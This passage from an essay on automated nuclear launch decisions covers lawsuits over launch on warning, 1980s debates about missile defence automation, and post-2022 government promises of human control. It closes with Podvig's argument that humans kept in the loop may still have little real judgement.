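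Since the appeals court did not rest its decision on the political question doctrine, Johnson could try again with better evidence. The same court issued another opinion on launch on warning in 1988, reported at 851 F.2d 233. Judge Beezer described the appellant as a California resident challenging the "implementation" of the policy. This challenge answered the earlier criticism more directly than a claim that the government was threatening to adopt the policy. The litigation did not end the practice, and no court declared it unconstitutional.

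Other plaintiffs got further with a narrower claim. In *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the same appeals court heard a challenge to a network of radio towers that the Air Force was building to carry messages during a nuclear war. The court held that the group could sue because its members lived near the towers or used the land around them, and that the suit did not raise a political question because the group was not attacking defence policy itself. The plaintiffs still lost their main point, since the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war.

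Judges were therefore willing to consider where the Air Force could put a tower and which studies it had to complete first. This did not help Johnson, who objected to the decision that the towers and missiles would serve. The courts did not decide whether a president may commit himself in advance to act on a computer's warning, or whether a person who approves a launch must have enough time to judge it.

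### Shooting down missiles without asking the president

At the hearing, a judge asked Brisson whether it mattered if missiles launched on warning were meant to intercept an attack or to strike the enemy. She said it did. Johnson objected only to retaliatory missiles, so Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was outside his case.

The two kinds of automation were easy to confuse in the mid-1980s because the government discussed one openly and kept the other secret. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) opened with Reagan's March 1983 challenge to American scientists to find a way of countering nuclear missiles. A defence that hit missiles soon after launch would have to act within a minute or two, leaving little time for a president to decide.

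DARPA's 1983 Strategic Computing plan promised a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for a naval carrier group. None of these projects would have launched nuclear missiles, but the plan gave defence against such missiles as an extreme case in which "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". It also noted that commanders were particularly worried about autonomous systems during the shift from peace to war, when the rules on using force might change quickly.

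Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, all members of CPSR, criticized the plan in 1985. They argued that an AI system could behave inappropriately in a situation its designers had not foreseen, and that nobody should use one to make decisions where an error could be devastating. Their argument was similar to Borning's objection to expert systems, but it applied to defensive weapons as well as retaliation.

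At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, officials explained how little time a missile defence would have to act. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied, "I certainly haven't."

Senator Joseph Biden was worried that a mistake might provoke a Soviet attack. When he supposed that the president might make one, Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, suggested that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". Biden replied that he did not want Cooper running the program. Cooper may have meant a system that would block a president's order, similar to the computer's veto in the strict two-key rule, or one that would act in the president's place, which would remove the human key.

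The difference between interception and retaliation still matters because a retaliatory missile fired by mistake would kill people in the Soviet Union, while many of the proposed defensive weapons could not reach the ground. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the Pentagon's panel on missile defence software, reported the view that the lasers would not penetrate the atmosphere and could at worst destroy a harmless rocket or satellite. One panel member thought the software might be easier to build than a banking system, partly because there would be "fewer people in the loop".

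Two things weaken this reassurance. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have taken the destruction of a satellite as the start of an attack, especially if the satellite watched for American launches. The panel also made an exception for a scheme associated with the physicist Edward Teller, in which lasers powered by nuclear explosions would "pop up" into space on a warning of attack. An automatic version would have fired nuclear devices on warning, but for defence, so it would not have fallen clearly on either side of Brisson's distinction.

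### What present promises would forbid

Concern about AI has led several governments to promise publicly that a person will decide, which Johnson could not get a court to require. Their promises cover different parts of the decision. Most would rule out a computer that launched missiles by itself, but a two-key design is harder to exclude because it includes a person.

The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is valuable because it extends the promise beyond the final order to the assessment of the warning. But an operator with a key or a supervisor with a casting vote would satisfy the promise, and the review did not require either to have evidence from outside the computer.

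Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar statement that August, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in the same range of actions. "Control" is a stronger word than "involvement", and it raises a problem for the strict two-key rule. If the computer reports no attack, its key prevents a launch even when every person involved believes there is one. A government could reasonably argue that people have then lost control of the decision, although they can still refuse to launch.

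Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from June 2022, promised "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons at all times. The word "political" appears to mean that an elected leader, not just an officer, must make the decision. A two-key design could meet this standard if it sent its result to the prime minister as advice, but not if it sent the result directly to the missiles, even with a human operator and a supervisor.

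Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, went further than the written policy when he said that AI "should not be in the loop" or deciding how and when to use a nuclear weapon. Taken literally, this would forbid giving a key to a computer that used AI. It is unclear how it would apply to an ordinary program, or to an AI system that analysed sensor data but left the decision to a person.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American government had already made this commitment and had been publicly urging China and Russia to match it. The statement covered only the decision itself, so a computer could still interpret warnings of an attack and recommend a launch, provided that a person decided whether to accept the recommendation. It was also a political understanding, with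 no agreed way to check what either country's computers did.

Congress stated in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a launch that went ahead because the supervisor had not answered would violate the principle. The act is clearer on this point than the promises of human control, since a government could claim that a person with a ten-second veto was in control.

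The act offers less protection at the earlier stage, when the president decides whether to launch. It requires human action to carry out the president's decision, but missile crews would carry out a launch order even if the president had acted on a false warning. It also describes what AI "should not" do, without setting a penalty or giving anyone a right to sue.

Some members of Congress had wanted a firmer rule. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a bill to ban federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". They defined this as control over the choice of targets and over the time, place and manner of an attack. The bill, which did not pass, would still have allowed a computer to hold one of two keys, as long as a person controlled those things. The definition also did not mention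 the evidence of an incoming attack, which was the main problem in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

The table shows how the main commitments would apply to three arrangements, based on the plainest reading of their words. A government that wanted more freedom could probably find a looser reading.

| Commitment | Computer launches alone | Computer and a person must both agree | Launch goes ahead unless a person stops it |
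|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022: a human "in the loop" | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden, if the human must approve |
| US, British and French paper, 2022: "human control and involvement" | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the computer's veto counts as a loss of control | Unclear |
| British strategy, 2022: "human political control" | Forbidden | Allowed, if a political leader decides | Unclear |
| Blinken: AI not "in the loop" | Forbidden for AI | Forbidden for AI | Forbidden for AI |
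| Biden and Xi, 2024: "human control over the decision" | Forbidden | Allowed, with the same doubt about a veto | Unclear |
| US defence act, 2024: "positive human actions" | Contrary to stated policy | Allowed | Contrary to stated policy |

None of the written commitments clearly forbids the casting vote. The computer and the supervisor could outvote an operator who had checked the sensors and found no missiles, and the government could still truthfully say that a person had approved the launch.

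International agreement on even these modest terms is incomplete. In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, calling for people to keep control of such systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes suggest that both countries were reluctant to accept even a non-binding international standard, but do not show that either wants computers to launch missiles. The American government already had a similar policy of its own.

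A citizen who suspected a government of breaking one of these promises would face many of Johnson's problems. A court would want evidence of what the launch procedures contained, but they are secret. An American plaintiff could now cite an act of Congress, which Johnson could not, but the act is a statement of policy and gives a judge little to enforce.

A president who kept every promise about human control might still have only a few minutes to decide. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that having so many weapons ready to fire made an accidental or unauthorized launch too likely. Barack Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller part in American planning. The National Security Archive noted in 2019 that neither changed the posture as president, perhaps to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

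### Podvig's doubt about the person in the loop

Podvig, the analyst of Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, agrees that people should stay in the loop but thinks that governments expect too much of them. He argues that computers already process almost everything a president or a warning officer knows about a missile attack. AI can still affect this evidence even if it is kept out of the final decision, and Podvig doubts that it matters much whether the program processing the evidence counts as AI.

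He uses the false alerts of June 1980 to show what can go wrong. People were in the loop throughout and had sensor data that showed no attack, but their procedures pushed them towards treating the display as a possible attack.

Podvig then asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a string of implausible numbers. An officer could still have phoned NORAD, but the call might not have settled anything if nobody there understood how the system had reached its assessment. This is a good objection to a check that consists only of asking someone else about the same program. It is weaker if NORAD can look at sensor data that did not pass through the program, as its staff could in 1980.

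Podvig places more weight on the assumptions behind a command system than on its technology. Planners who believe an attack could come at any minute will write procedures that favour a quick response and train officers to think the same way. They may try to include safeguards, but he expects the original assumption to dominate both the checklists and the officers' judgement. On this view, adding an operator's key to a system built for launch on warning would change less than its designers hoped, because the operator would have learned the same assumption.

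The record of June 1980 does not fully support such a pessimistic view, at least for peacetime. The officers had learned to prepare for a sudden Soviet attack, yet they quickly recognized the data as false.

Podvig's argument shows why the wording of the promises can reassure people more than it should. Modern governments have mostly promised that a person will decide, which does not answer Johnson's allegation that there was no time for "competent judgment". A government could keep most of these promises by leaving the decision to an officer with three minutes, one screen and instructions to treat any warning as a possible attack.
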